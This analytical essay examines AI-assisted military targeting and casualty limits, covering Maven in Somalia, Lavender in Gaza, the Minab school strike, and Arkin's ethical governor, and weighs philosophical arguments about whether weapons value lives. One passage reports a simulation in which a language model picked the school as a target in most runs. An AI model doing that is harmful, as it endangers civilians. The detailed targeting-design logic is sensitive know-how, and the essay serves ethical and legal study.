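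Delegation may not explain the deaths, however. In the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, commanders also received more authority to approve strikes, but the partly declassified report that The Cipher Brief discussed concluded that delegation was not a major factor in the increase in civilian casualties. It is also hard to show that a strict rule saves lives. *Double Standards* notes that earlier scholars had used casualty data from the same organisation to support opposite claims about the near-certainty rule in Pakistan.

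The casualty records also have limits. In February 2020, The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reported an Airwars count of 71 to 139 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years. Airwars must therefore have raised its minimum since 2020, which is reasonable for an organisation that keeps investigating old strikes. But if researchers find out more about recent strikes than older ones, part of the rise after 2017 could reflect better records.

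The military's figures are no more reliable. In 2020 Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian deaths in Somalia. In 2019 it said that the insurgent group al-Shabaab used old or doctored footage and forced local people to make false claims. The 2026 article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", which doesn't address the numbers from Somalia.

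To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes relied on it, which the Pentagon rarely discloses, or compare Somalia with a similar country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven was absent. Airwars had neither kind of evidence, and its partner The Intercept calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI from a large enough sample. The analysis cannot show that Maven caused additional deaths. It also doesn't support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, though it can't rule that out. Looser rules could have raised deaths sharply while better detection reduced them slightly, producing the same totals.

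Targeting software could nevertheless plausibly increase deaths while everyone respects the limit. A casualty limit normally applies to one strike at a time. If software lets an army find and strike twice as many targets, and each strike is expected to kill one civilian, the expected total doubles without any strike exceeding the limit. Maven's purposes included finding more targets and speeding up strikes, so the rise in Somalia is at least consistent with its design.

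### Gaza: who chose the numbers?

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* published an account of the war in Gaza based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and then scored other people in Gaza on how closely they resembled those members. The officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. A manual check of a sample had found that about one in ten of those marked had been misidentified. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

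The officers also said that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior fighter, and sometimes more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander. They said it had accepted about 300 in one strike on a particularly senior commander.

Later reporting supports much of what these anonymous sources said about the limits. In December 2024, the *New York Times* reported, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians each, even when the targets were ordinary fighters. In earlier wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and had rarely accepted a risk to ten or more. A second order limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger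 to 500 a day, but the army dropped this limit two days later. When targeting a few Hamas leaders, commanders approved strikes that endangered more than 100 people. The *Times* also reported that the army tightened some rules from November 2023 and halved the number of civilians it would endanger to kill a low-ranking fighter who posed no immediate threat.

The Israeli military disputed much of the *+972* account. It said it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the legal definition. It also said it assessed each strike individually and did not carry out attacks in which the expected civilian harm was excessive. It later acknowledged to the *New York Times* that its rules had changed after 7 October,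 but maintained that its forces had followed the law.

The two sides disagree about what Lavender was and how carefully people checked its results, but neither claims that it chose the casualty limits. According to the officers, software scored people and proposed names, while commanders decided what score was high enough to make someone a target, which is close to choosing a firing threshold. Commanders separately decided how many civilians could be killed in a strike on him. Lavender would have produced the same list if that limit had been zero, but far fewer of the people on it would have been dead by November.

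The number of civilian deaths allowed still depended on both the casualty limit and the length of the target list. A limit of 15 per target allows up to 15,000 expected deaths if there are 1,000 targets and up to 150,000 if there are 10,000. The same limit therefore allows far more deaths when software can supply thousands of names in a few weeks than when an army takes months to identify a few hundred people. The short-lived cap of 500 a day could have restrained the total, but people removed it.

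Software also seems to have affected the estimates. According to *+972*, the army estimated how many people were in a house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of residents who appeared to have left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house of ten was counted as having five people. But families usually leave together. If five households of ten had left a street and five had stayed, the estimated total for the street would be right, but each house would be counted as having five people when it had either ten or none. Under a limit of five, a strike on a house with ten people in it would go ahead.

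The officers described another program that alerted them when a suspect entered his home, where he was easier to find. Striking suspects at home endangered their relatives before such software existed. In Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, an investigation of 884 air operations, the former Pentagon official Wes Bryant explains that forces may find a target more easily at home during the night or around dawn, when children and other relatives can also be there. A choice that makes attackers more likely to have found the right man can therefore also increase the number of people killed with him.

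### Iran and the school in Minab

By 2026, Maven had grown from a tool for detecting objects in drone video into a system for planning strikes. The *Washington Post* reported in March that the US military used it with Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the war against Iran. Anthropic was then in a public dispute with the Pentagon about military uses of its models. The paper's sources said the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. People still approved the strikes. Ranking targets by importance is closer to assessing military advantage, which is part of judging proportionality, than anything Maven did in Somalia, but the reports don't indicate that the software decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable for a target.

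On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab, beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The death toll is disputed. Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*, a Russian-language article from Azerbaijan, cites research that attributes the strike to the United States and puts the toll at over 150 civilians. Iranian officials have given figures closer to 170. President Trump at first blamed Iran. The *New York Times* then reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible, and that officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The school building had once been part of the base, but satellite images showed that a fence had separated the two for years.

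If that account is right, the officers misidentified the target, and a stricter casualty limit would probably not have saved anyone. Planners who believe a building is a barracks expect the people inside to be military personnel, so they might estimate that the strike will kill no civilians, which would satisfy even a limit of zero.

The preliminary finding of outdated coordinates counts against two other explanations. If the missile had been aimed at the base and gone astray, the weapon would have been at fault, and a casualty estimate that assumes accurate delivery would not have caught that either. If planners had known that the building was a school and decided that the base was worth the risk, their judgement of proportionality would have been at fault. Under a low limit on civilian deaths, that decision would have gone to somebody more senior, who might have refused.

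It is also unclear whether software contributed. Public reports link Maven and Claude to the campaign, but they don't establish that either proposed the school as a target. An old database entry can mislead a human analyst as easily as a program. Speed may have mattered in either case. US forces struck about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours, which may have left little time for new surveillance of each building. That check was the most likely to have saved the school, because someone watching on a school morning would have seen children arriving.

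Language models can make this kind of mistake. Minval Politika describes a simulation by the American start-up Vals AI in which Claude Opus 5.5 selected the Minab school as a target in 70% of runs of one scenario. Anthropic released that model months after the strike, so the test isn't evidence of what happened in February, but it suggests that adding a newer language model to the process would not reliably have caught the error.

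Similar failures happened before anyone used language models for targeting. *Mistakes in War* (2024) cites the American bombing that killed 42 people at a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The military called both mistakes.

Maven was more directly involved in the 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, recounts that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he had been heading home from an olive press with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results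 of a second review.

If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the mistake was to conclude that the people in it were a threat. Because of that conclusion, all three men counted as enemies, and the expected number of civilian deaths was zero.

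## Can a weapon apply a casualty limit that people set in advance?

In the strikes described so far, somebody approved each attack and could look at the estimate of civilian deaths first. An autonomous weapon would have to compare the estimate with the limit without human help. Comparing two numbers is easy, but producing a reliable estimate is harder, and so is stating the limit precisely enough that a weapon following it does what the commander intended.

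### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed what is probably the best-known system for such checks. His final report to the US Army office that funded the work, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described an artificial "conscience" that would keep a robot's use of force within the laws of war.

Its central part is the ethical governor, which takes its name from the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe bounds. The governor sits between the control software, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor can let it through, replace it with a permissible action or block it. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, give the checks in this order:

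1. The weapon must have identified the target with enough certainty, which amounts to a firing threshold.
2. The attack must not break any prohibition. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's orders on when it may fight. Breaking one is enough to stop the attack.
3. At least one rule of engagement must require the attack. Otherwise the weapon holds its fire, even if attacking would be lawful.
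4. The weapon must be able to attack without causing more civilian harm than the target's military importance justifies.

Each prohibition is a short logical formula. The one that protects cultural property applies when the weapon has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. This check doesn't weigh anything, so it would stop an attack on a tank about to shell a town as readily as an attack on a parked lorry. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the operator and requests a new plan.

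The last check involves weighing, or at least a substitute for it. The software estimates the harm from different weapons and release positions, then looks up the result in a table. The prototype's table ranks a target's military necessity from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
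| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's team invented these entries for the demonstration. People made moral judgements when they filled in the table, and they make more whenever they rank a convoy as a 2 instead of a 3. The table sets no casualty limit for targets of the highest rank.

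Zając objects that tables of this kind only move the vagueness, because people then have to argue about what "medium" means instead of what "excessive" means. A weapon needs numbers to apply the table, so somebody would have to enter them, for example that one or two deaths are "low" and three to ten are "medium". The table then becomes a set of casualty limits, one for each rank of target.

The order of the search also matters. As written, the prototype's algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and finds the release position that would do the least harm. It tries a less effective weapon only if the table forbids that much harm. The algorithm can therefore choose a bomb that would kill one civilian even though a smaller missile might have killed nobody. According to Thorne, human analysts similarly accept the first solution that does the required damage and stays under the threshold.

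This falls short of the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle, which Arkin and colleagues say they follow. It requires attackers to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible, not just to keep them at a tolerable level. There may be good reasons to prefer the bomb, which in the prototype's invented figures had a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy, against 20% for the missile. But that preference is a choice between military success and civilian lives, and it is much harder to see in the order of a search than in a table.

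### What the simulations showed

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The control software proposed an attack, and the governor blocked it because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The number of mourners made no difference, so the same rule would have protected a cemetery with only soldiers in it. If the drone had found a funeral procession on an open road, the decision would have depended on the casualty estimate.

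In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building and chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. It could choose that position only because people had decided that a target this important justified some civilian deaths.

The scenarios show that the logic works on a computer when the facts are already known, but not that a drone could find out those facts. Arkin and colleagues assumed that the weapon could identify targets accurately. They conceded that this was "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expected machines to outperform people eventually. They also used hypothetical figures for the weapons' effects.

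The team also built a prototype that advises operators, before a mission, about their responsibility for using the robot, and a simulated form of guilt, discussed below. Arkin also recommended designing the control software so that its proposals respect ethical constraints from the start, but his final report includes no prototype of this. In the demonstrations, the control software tried to attack every enemy it identified, and the governor was the only thing stopping it. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes Arkin's description of the project's first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

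### Judging in advance

Arkin's governor still has to match a level of harm to a level of military importance during the mission. Zając would have people make that judgment beforehand. In his view, programmers and commanders make the decisions, not the autonomous weapons themselves, so we should ask whether people can judge proportionality for a weapon ahead of time. He describes three ways to do this.

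One way to apply a limit is to use the weapons only where there are no civilians. Zając thinks this covers almost all air combat, most naval combat and some land warfare, for example in deserts and fortified zones. Commanders could also mark out an area and a period in which they expect no civilians. The limit is then effectively zero, apart from trivial damage such as a felled tree in a dense forest. Near civilians, a weapon could still avoid harm by taking risks that nobody would ask of a soldier, such as letting the enemy shoot first. But a commander may wrongly believe that a valley is empty, and a limit of zero protects only the people whom the commander or the weapon knows about.

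A commander could also set a limit for one named target. Suppose she orders a strike on a bridge and judges that destroying it before tomorrow's offensive would justify up to two civilian deaths. The weapon flies to the bridge, estimates how many civilians the strike would kill, and attacks only if the estimate is two or lower. Zając points out that human pilots already carry out strikes on similar terms. They often know little about why a target matters, so their superiors make the judgement for them.

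The weapon in the valley would need the remaining route, which covers targets that nobody has seen yet. Commanders would attach what Zając calls a "price tag" to a class of target, such as tanks, in one sector of the front, and revise it every few days. He restricts this to strikes on military hardware in wars of attrition, where destroying a working tank nearly always helps a little. The weapon couldn't detect that a particular tank was blocking the road for a major offensive, so it would count only the general benefit of destroying a tank. Zając concludes that it would routinely underestimate what a strike achieves and hold its fire more often than a person would.

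That holds only if commanders base the casualty limit on the lowest military value a working tank can have. If they base it on the average value, the limit will allow too many civilian deaths for every tank that matters less than average.

Abandoned tanks are worth even less, and Zając expects weapons to have trouble recognising them. He says that people make this mistake too, and that commanders should allow for it when they set the limit. Suppose one tank in four is abandoned, so the commander lowers the limit from two deaths to one. The weapon would no longer attack an abandoned tank if doing so would kill a couple living beside it, but it could still attack one beside the home of someone who lives alone. The lower limit reduces pointless deaths, but only better recognition of abandoned tanks would prevent them.

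### Why the weapon only estimates and compares

Zając holds that commanders and their staffs still do "all the moral and qualitative work" of judging how important the target is and how much harm it justifies. The weapon estimates the harm and compares that estimate with the number they entered. If the commander changes the limit for the bridge from two to zero, the weapon's estimate stays the same and only the result of the comparison can change. The weapon never needs information about what the bridge or a civilian is worth. This doesn't settle whether following a limit could itself count as valuing lives.

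People's judgements also shape the estimate. The weapon's sensors could not detect the later deaths caused by damage to a power station or waterworks, so Zając proposes that the staff list such places in advance. Programmers could then add a large number of deaths to the estimate whenever a strike would damage one, or forbid the strike. The weapon would avoid a pumping station without understanding why clean water matters.

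This division of labour depends on the limit still being right when the weapon arrives. Zając would allow hours, or perhaps a day, for a strike on a named target. A rail link will probably matter as much tomorrow as it does today, but a building that is central to the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. If that happens and nobody can contact the weapon, it may carry out a disproportionate strike. Zając compares this to a strike by a pilot or submarine crew who are out of contact and acting on old orders, and he thinks it no more criminal.

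The comparison is fair about the lost radio link. But a pilot who sees that the bridge has already collapsed can turn back without new orders, while the weapon turns back only if somebody has programmed it to check. Engineers could add that check, and could make the limit drop to zero after a set time, but they would have to anticipate each way a target might stop mattering.

### Objections to price tags

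Zając's proposal goes against the views of several lawyers. Marcus Wagner (not Arkin's co-author) argues that nobody can work out in advance what destroying a radar station at a given time will be worth. Zając agrees that nobody can know this value apart from a particular war or battle, but he thinks commanders can often know it an hour or more before the attack. Artillery shells and torpedoes take time to arrive, so commanders could never use them if they could never judge a target's value before impact.

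This shows that some delay is acceptable, but not how much. A shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, and the gunners have usually chosen its target, whereas a price tag may apply for days to tanks that nobody has found yet. So the reply supports limits for named targets much better than it supports price tags. To defend price tags, Zając has to rely on his other claim, that a working tank always has some minimum value while the war goes on. He allows for exceptions, such as an enemy about to surrender.

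Louise Doswald-Beck objects that nobody can say a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając accepts that no exact figure exists, but thinks reasonable people can still agree on clear cases. They can agree, for example, that killing one civilian to destroy a tank usually isn't excessive and that killing a hundred usually is. He argues that if people couldn't agree even on that, commanders and judges could not apply the rule of proportionality at all.

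A weapon needs one number, but the clear cases leave everything between one and a hundred deaths open. The best answer is to set the limit near the bottom of that range. A limit of two can be a sensible rule even if a third death wouldn't make the strike wrong, just as 18 can be a sensible voting age even though people's judgment doesn't suddenly improve at 18. Zając mentions a strict standard, proposed by the philosopher Adil Haque, which forbids any attack that is not clearly proportionate, and he believes his routes could meet it. That is plausible with a limit of one or two deaths per tank, but not with a limit of 20, because reasonable people would disagree about many of the strikes. The mechanism doesn't make commanders choose a low limit, and Zając reports that they tend to overrate the advantage of the attacks they favour.

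Daniele Amoroso argues that setting casualty limits in advance trivialises the judgement by turning it into arithmetic. He cites Wagner and Doswald-Beck, and adds that a careful assessment has to consider what kinds of civilians and buildings are at risk, as well as indirect effects. Amoroso would give some groups, such as children, more weight than others. Zając rejects this because he fears that ranking civilians would make it easier to treat the lower-ranked ones as acceptable targets. Staff can classify buildings and infrastructure in advance, and Zając thinks they have to anyway, because a tank commander may not be able to tell a waterworks from any other building.

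Zając responds to the charge that a formula is inhuman by arguing that medicine relies on formulas too. Few people would have wanted each local doctor to distribute COVID vaccines by intuition. But a vaccine formula determines whom to help first, while a casualty limit determines how many bystanders an army may kill for its own advantage, so someone could accept the first and reject the second. The comparison does show that writing a rule in advance isn't callous in itself. A rule also has a clear benefit for civilians, because two families living beside similar tanks in the same sector would get the same protection regardless of a pilot's mood.

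Amoroso's worry is strongest for large, unusual attacks, and Zając concedes the point there. He wants people to assess each strike on a named target individually, and keeps casualty limits set in advance for decisions that armies make thousands of times in a war. Even so, a commander who renews the limit every few days could stop thinking about it, and Zając's defence of rules doesn't prevent that.

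### Who shades the estimate?

Zając also sees an advantage for machines in the comparison itself. He finds it easy to imagine a human pilot who wants a strike to succeed adjusting his estimate, perhaps without realising it, until the limit allows the strike. With a limit of two, a pilot who sees signs of three people in a house might persuade himself that one has left. Software has no stake in the strike, so it gives the same estimate whether the target beside the house is a general or a broken-down lorry, provided the buildings and the weapons are alike. Zając doesn't present this as a finding, or claim that software would be free of bias in general.

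Software can still underestimate deaths in a similar way, without wanting anything. Suppose a strike would kill three people from any release position, but the software's estimate for each position is equally likely to be two, three or four. If the limit is two, each position has a one-in-three chance of passing by mistake. If the software searches ten positions for the lowest estimate and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%, even though a strike from that position would still kill three people.

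This matters because Arkin's governor and Thorne's proposed system would both search through many options. Thorne would like software to compare hundreds of scenarios for the same target. Searching saves lives when some options really are safer, as when one angle of attack would spare the house. Engineers could guard against errors that make an option look safer than it is by checking the chosen option with a separate estimate, or by requiring the first estimate to be well below the limit.

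A separate estimate won't help if both estimates use the same bad data. Thorne notes that American planners relied on population figures that were updated once a year and reflected peacetime habits. If refugees have doubled the number of people in every house, a weapon with a limit of two civilian deaths per strike may repeatedly kill four. Some pilots would make the same mistake, but others might notice the crowded courtyards.

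### What does a limit of two deaths limit?

Even with perfect data, a casualty forecast is usually a range of possible outcomes, so a limit set as a single number is ambiguous unless people also specify which part of the range it applies to.

Suppose the limit is two deaths. A strike on a depot will certainly kill the night watchman and nobody else. A strike on a bunker will probably kill no civilians, but there is a 5% chance that 20 people are sheltering in the cellar next door, and all of them would die. The average number of deaths is the same:

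- Depot: 1 × 1 = 1
- Bunker: 0.05 × 20 = 1

If the limit applies to the average number of deaths, both strikes go ahead. If it applies to the worst plausible case, the weapon can attack the depot, where that case is one death, but not the bunker, where it is 20 and the limit is two.

The programmers also have to decide how probable an outcome must be to count as "plausible." If they ignore outcomes with a probability below 1%, the weapon can't attack the bunker. If they ignore outcomes with a probability below 10%, the bunker looks safer than the depot, because its worst plausible case is no deaths. A worst-case limit therefore has to specify both a number of deaths and a probability, for example "no more than a 1% chance of killing more than two people."

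As with the near-certainty rule for drone strikes, the choice depends on how much worse a massacre is than the same number of separate deaths. A worst-case limit guards against massacres but can allow more deaths overall. For example, it would permit a strike certain to kill two people but forbid the strike on the bunker, which would kill one on average.

People can also confuse the two kinds of figure. In June 2019, President Trump called off a strike on Iran after hearing that it would kill about 150 people. According to Thorne, that figure was a worst case for a daytime attack, but the strike was planned for night, and the president seems to have taken the figure as a certainty. Mistaking an average for a maximum could have the opposite result and let an attack go ahead. Zając's proposal does not address the choice between an average and a worst case, and Arkin's table has columns for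 amounts of harm but none for probabilities. A human commander can ask what a figure means when she sees it, but someone has to settle this for an autonomous weapon before launch.

### Two hundred strikes

A limit on each strike also does not cap the total number of civilian deaths. If an army carries out 200 strikes like the one on the depot, 200 civilians will die without any strike exceeding the limit of two.

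If the army carries out 200 strikes like the one on the bunker, the average death toll is also 200, but the deaths come in groups of 20, so it should expect about ten massacres. If the strikes are independent, the chance of avoiding any massacre is 0.95²⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 28,000. A rule that ignores any outcome with a probability below 10% in a single strike would allow all 200, although a massacre is practically certain over the campaign.

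A large total doesn't prove that the strikes were disproportionate. If each one destroyed a tank, the army has destroyed 200 tanks and killed 200 civilians, the same ratio as before. But destroying the last 50 tanks may bring little military benefit if the enemy is already retreating. Zając cites a suggestion that could help: program the expected military advantage to change with the number of targets already destroyed. The limit might start at two civilian deaths per tank and fall to zero as the enemy runs out of tanks.

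Zając also quotes a Red Cross commentary on the law, according to which a coordinated attack in many places "can only be judged in its entirety." He uses this to argue that senior commanders, not pilots, should judge proportionality in such attacks. It is an equally good reason not to rely on a limit for each tank. If the 200 strikes belong to one offensive, somebody has to decide whether the whole offensive is worth 200 civilian lives, and no comparison made by a single weapon covers that question.

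Commanders could also limit the total, as Israel briefly did when it capped the number of people endangered each day at 500. Autonomous weapons would then need a shared count. If they can't communicate, commanders could divide the limit beforehand, so that ten weapons with a joint limit of 50 expected deaths get five each. A weapon that had used up its five would stop attacking near civilians, even if the other nine had killed nobody.

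Arkin's simulated guilt is one mechanism that does respond to the results of earlier attacks. According to a *New York Times* report that Barker relays in *Robotic Guilt*, the software compares the destruction it expected from a weapon with the destruction that occurred. If the difference is too great, a guilt level crosses a threshold and the robot stops using that weapon. This could stop the attacks based on outdated population figures, because four people would keep dying where the software predicted two, as long as somebody or something counted the dead. It would not stop the 200 strikes on depots, because each one kills the one person the software predicted and the guilt level never rises.

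## Does a weapon that keeps to a casualty limit value the lives it spares?

Suppose commanders give an autonomous weapon a limit of three civilian deaths per attack and tell it to gain as much military value as it can within that limit. Their staff have scored the possible targets in points. The weapon has one missile left and two targets in range:

- Attack A would gain 10 points and kill three civilians.
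- Attack B would gain 9.9 points and kill nobody.

The weapon carries out attack A, which scores a tenth of a point more than the other attack but kills three more people. Both attacks are within the casualty limit, so the weapon compares only their points.

A different weapon might subtract c points for each death. A then scores 10 − 3c and B scores 9.9, so the weapon chooses B if c is more than about 0.033. That is an extremely small penalty for a death. A weapon that subtracted 0.034 points per death would choose B, even though it would kill 294 people to gain 10 points if nothing else stopped it.

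The weapon with the limit would also reject an attack that was worth 1,000 points but killed four people. Choosing A implies that each death subtracts less than 0.033 points from an attack's value, while rejecting the 1,000-point attack implies that each death subtracts more than 250. No single value per life could produce both choices, so a limit alone is not a way of weighing lives against gains.

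Attack A would probably be unlawful even if three deaths were not excessive for a 10-point target. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who can choose between objectives offering a similar advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Engineers could program a version of this rule, for example by making the weapon choose the attack with the fewest deaths among all those within half a point of the best. The weapon would then choose B. But if B gained only 9.4 points, it would fall outside that range, and the weapon would choose A and kill three people.

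### A price for each death

Suppose the engineers instead program a penalty of 1 point per death. A now scores 7, so the weapon chooses B by a wide margin. Whatever targets it finds, it will give up anything less than a point to avoid a death, and accept a death to gain anything more. War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man* contrasts programs whose every decision the programmer anticipated with programs that weigh the pros and cons of each option in terms of a goal. The weapon with the penalty is the second kind, and it can choose between A and B even if nobody foresaw them.

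A penalty of one point per death does not always protect civilians better than a limit does. An attack worth 1,000 points that killed 900 people would still score 100, so the weapon would carry it out unless the designers also kept a limit. The penalty's effect also depends on how the staff score the targets. If they rate a depot at 20 points instead of 10, the weapon will carry out an attack there that kills up to 19 people instead of nine, even though the penalty per death is the same.

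Still, every death now counts against an attack, and there is a reasonable case for calling this a preference. Part of the case comes from choice theory, the study of consistent choice in economics and philosophy. Suppose a chooser can rank any two options and never ranks them in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. We can then give each option in a finite set a number, called its utility, so that the chooser always takes the available option with the highest number. Many economists hold that having a preference is just choosing in this pattern, whatever goes on inside the chooser.

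An observer who had never seen the weapon's software could use its choices to work out how many points it deducts for each death. It chooses 3.2 points with no deaths over 5 points with two, so it must deduct more than 0.9 points per death. But it chooses 5 points with two deaths over 2.9 with none, so the deduction must be less than 1.05. Economists use a similar method to estimate what people will pay for a safer car.

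However, the weapon with only a limit also passes this test, since its choices never go in a circle. A utility function can represent them by giving every attack that kills three people or fewer a utility equal to its military points, and every attack that kills more a utility below that of holding fire. The first three deaths make no difference to this weapon, so having a utility function can't be enough for valuing lives.

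The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance distinguishes the two weapons better. Taking this stance means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, as chess players do when they assume that a chess program wants to protect its queen. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that if such predictions work reliably across many situations, there is no deeper fact about whether the thing really has those beliefs and desires. Assuming that the weapon wants to avoid killing civilians correctly predicts that the one with a penalty for civilian deaths chooses B, but gives the wrong prediction for the one with only a limit.

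Other writers also attribute some kind of agency to such machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* cites Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz's view that robots able to use information about the world to pursue their goals would display choice and intentional action. Misselhorn (2022) argues in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts* that artificial systems can be moral agents in a functional sense but lack the full moral agency of people. One can accept these views and conclude that the weapon that weighs civilian deaths against destroying targets has a thin preference about those deaths as well as about tanks.

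### Is the preference a moral one?

It is much harder to call this preference moral, because engineers set the penalty for each death and the weapon would follow any other number equally well. If the penalty is 0.01 points per death, A scores 9.97 and the weapon chooses it again. If somebody types −1 by mistake, each death adds a point, A scores 13, and the weapon starts to favour crowded places. Its estimates of who is in each house are still as accurate, but they give it no reason to reject the new number.

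The weapon also has no reason for the penalty it applies to civilian deaths. Suppose two commanders each choose a penalty of 1 point per death. One believes this is the most harm an army may decently ask civilians to bear. The other doesn't care about civilians but has calculated that each death sends the enemy new recruits, which sets his army back by about a point. Their weapons would make the same choices. Only the first commander has a moral preference, and nothing in either weapon reflects that difference.

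Arandjelović (2023), in *A Case for "Killer Robots"*, rejects the claim that machines cannot act for reasons. In his view, a reason is simply a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, whether synapses or artificial connections hold it. By that definition, the weapon has a reason for choosing B, because it represents the three deaths and the penalty for them. But the size of the penalty has no reason behind it, even by this broad definition, because nothing in the software supports 1 point over 0.01.

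Miller (2025) distinguishes aiming at an end from acting for its sake. A weapon whose objective penalizes civilian deaths aims at fewer deaths. To act for the sake of the people it spares, it would have to be committed to their survival as good in itself. Miller argues that machines can follow only non-moral stand-ins for moral requirements, such as a rule to shoot only at armed two-legged figures in light blue uniforms with no other figures close by. A weapon that got better at following this rule might spare more people, but in Miller's view it would have improved at detecting uniforms and figures without learning anything about who is innocent.

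Miller bases this on the disputed claim that moral properties can't be reduced to non-moral ones, and he applies it to AI systems in general. The case against this weapon doesn't depend on that claim, because whatever moral properties turn out to be, the weapon has no way of checking the weight it gives civilian deaths against them.

The result is the same if the weapon learns how many points to deduct for each death. Suppose engineers train software on 10,000 past decisions by commanders, and deducting 0.8 points per death reproduces those decisions best. Nobody typed in 0.8, and perhaps nobody knows it is there. But if the training examples had come from more ruthless commanders, the same procedure might have produced 0.2, and the software would have followed that just as reliably. Reinforcement learning is similar, since the weapon learns how to avoid the penalties its designers set, not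 whether they are the right size.

### The price implied by a limit

An economist can calculate an implied value for a civilian life from a casualty limit, even though the limit doesn't state one. Suppose a weapon has a limit of two deaths per mission and finds four targets, each with one civilian beside it who would die in an attack. The targets are a depot worth 10 points, a bridge worth 6, a radar worth 3 and a truck worth 1. The weapon attacks the depot and the bridge. If the commander allowed one more death, it could also attack the radar and gain 3 points.

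Those 3 points are the military value that the army gives up by not allowing one more death. Economists call this the limit's shadow price, which corresponds to a Lagrange multiplier in mathematics.

| Limit for the mission | Targets attacked | Points gained by allowing one more death |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 10 |
| 1 | Depot | 6 |
| 2 | Depot, bridge | 3 |
| 3 | Depot, bridge, radar | 1 |
| 4 | All four | 0 |

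A weapon with no casualty limit that subtracts 4 points for each death would make the same two attacks as a weapon with a limit of two. The commander who set that limit may seem to value a life at between 3 and 6 points, since she gave up the radar to spare someone but did not give up the bridge.

Now suppose the weapon also spots a rocket launcher worth 8 points, again with one civilian beside it. Under the limit of two, it attacks the depot and the launcher. Allowing one more death would now gain 6 points, because the weapon could also attack the bridge. The implied value of a life has doubled within minutes, although nobody has changed their view of what a life is worth. The weapon that counts each civilian death as a loss of 4 points would attack all three targets and kill three people.

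The implied price can also fall to zero. If another unit has already destroyed the depot and the bridge, and there is no launcher, the limit of two lets the weapon attack both the radar and the truck. Raising the limit by one death would gain nothing, so the implied price is zero, and the weapon kills a civilian to destroy a truck worth 1 point. The weapon with a price of 4 would attack neither target.

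A casualty limit therefore doesn't imply a fixed value for a life. We can't calculate one from the US limits in Iraq and Afghanistan either, because the result would depend on which targets were available in each war.

More precise weapons also change which attacks a limit allows. Suppose the limit is three deaths per attack and the army's only bomb would kill 12 people around a depot. The army can't attack, so all 12 are safe. If it then gets a precise missile that would kill only two of them, the attack is within the limit, and those two might die when they would otherwise never have been attacked. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, makes this point about real precision weapons in Army Technology's *Precision weapons and preventing collateral damage*.

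### Which tank, and beside whose house?

Nobody told the weapon to choose the depot over the radar, so this micro-choice within its permitted categories was in some sense its own. Leveringhaus argues that micro-choices matter less than they seem to. He imagines a weapon programmed to attack enemy combatants that attacks one of them and not two others nearby, and it may be impossible to find out why. He compares this to an artillery operator firing a mortar shell at enemy positions, where it might kill any of the soldiers or none. Often the only explanation for a particular soldier's death is that he was a combatant in the wrong place at the wrong time. Leveringhaus argues that if the shell does not violate that soldier's dignity, the weapon's micro-choice does not violate its target's dignity either.

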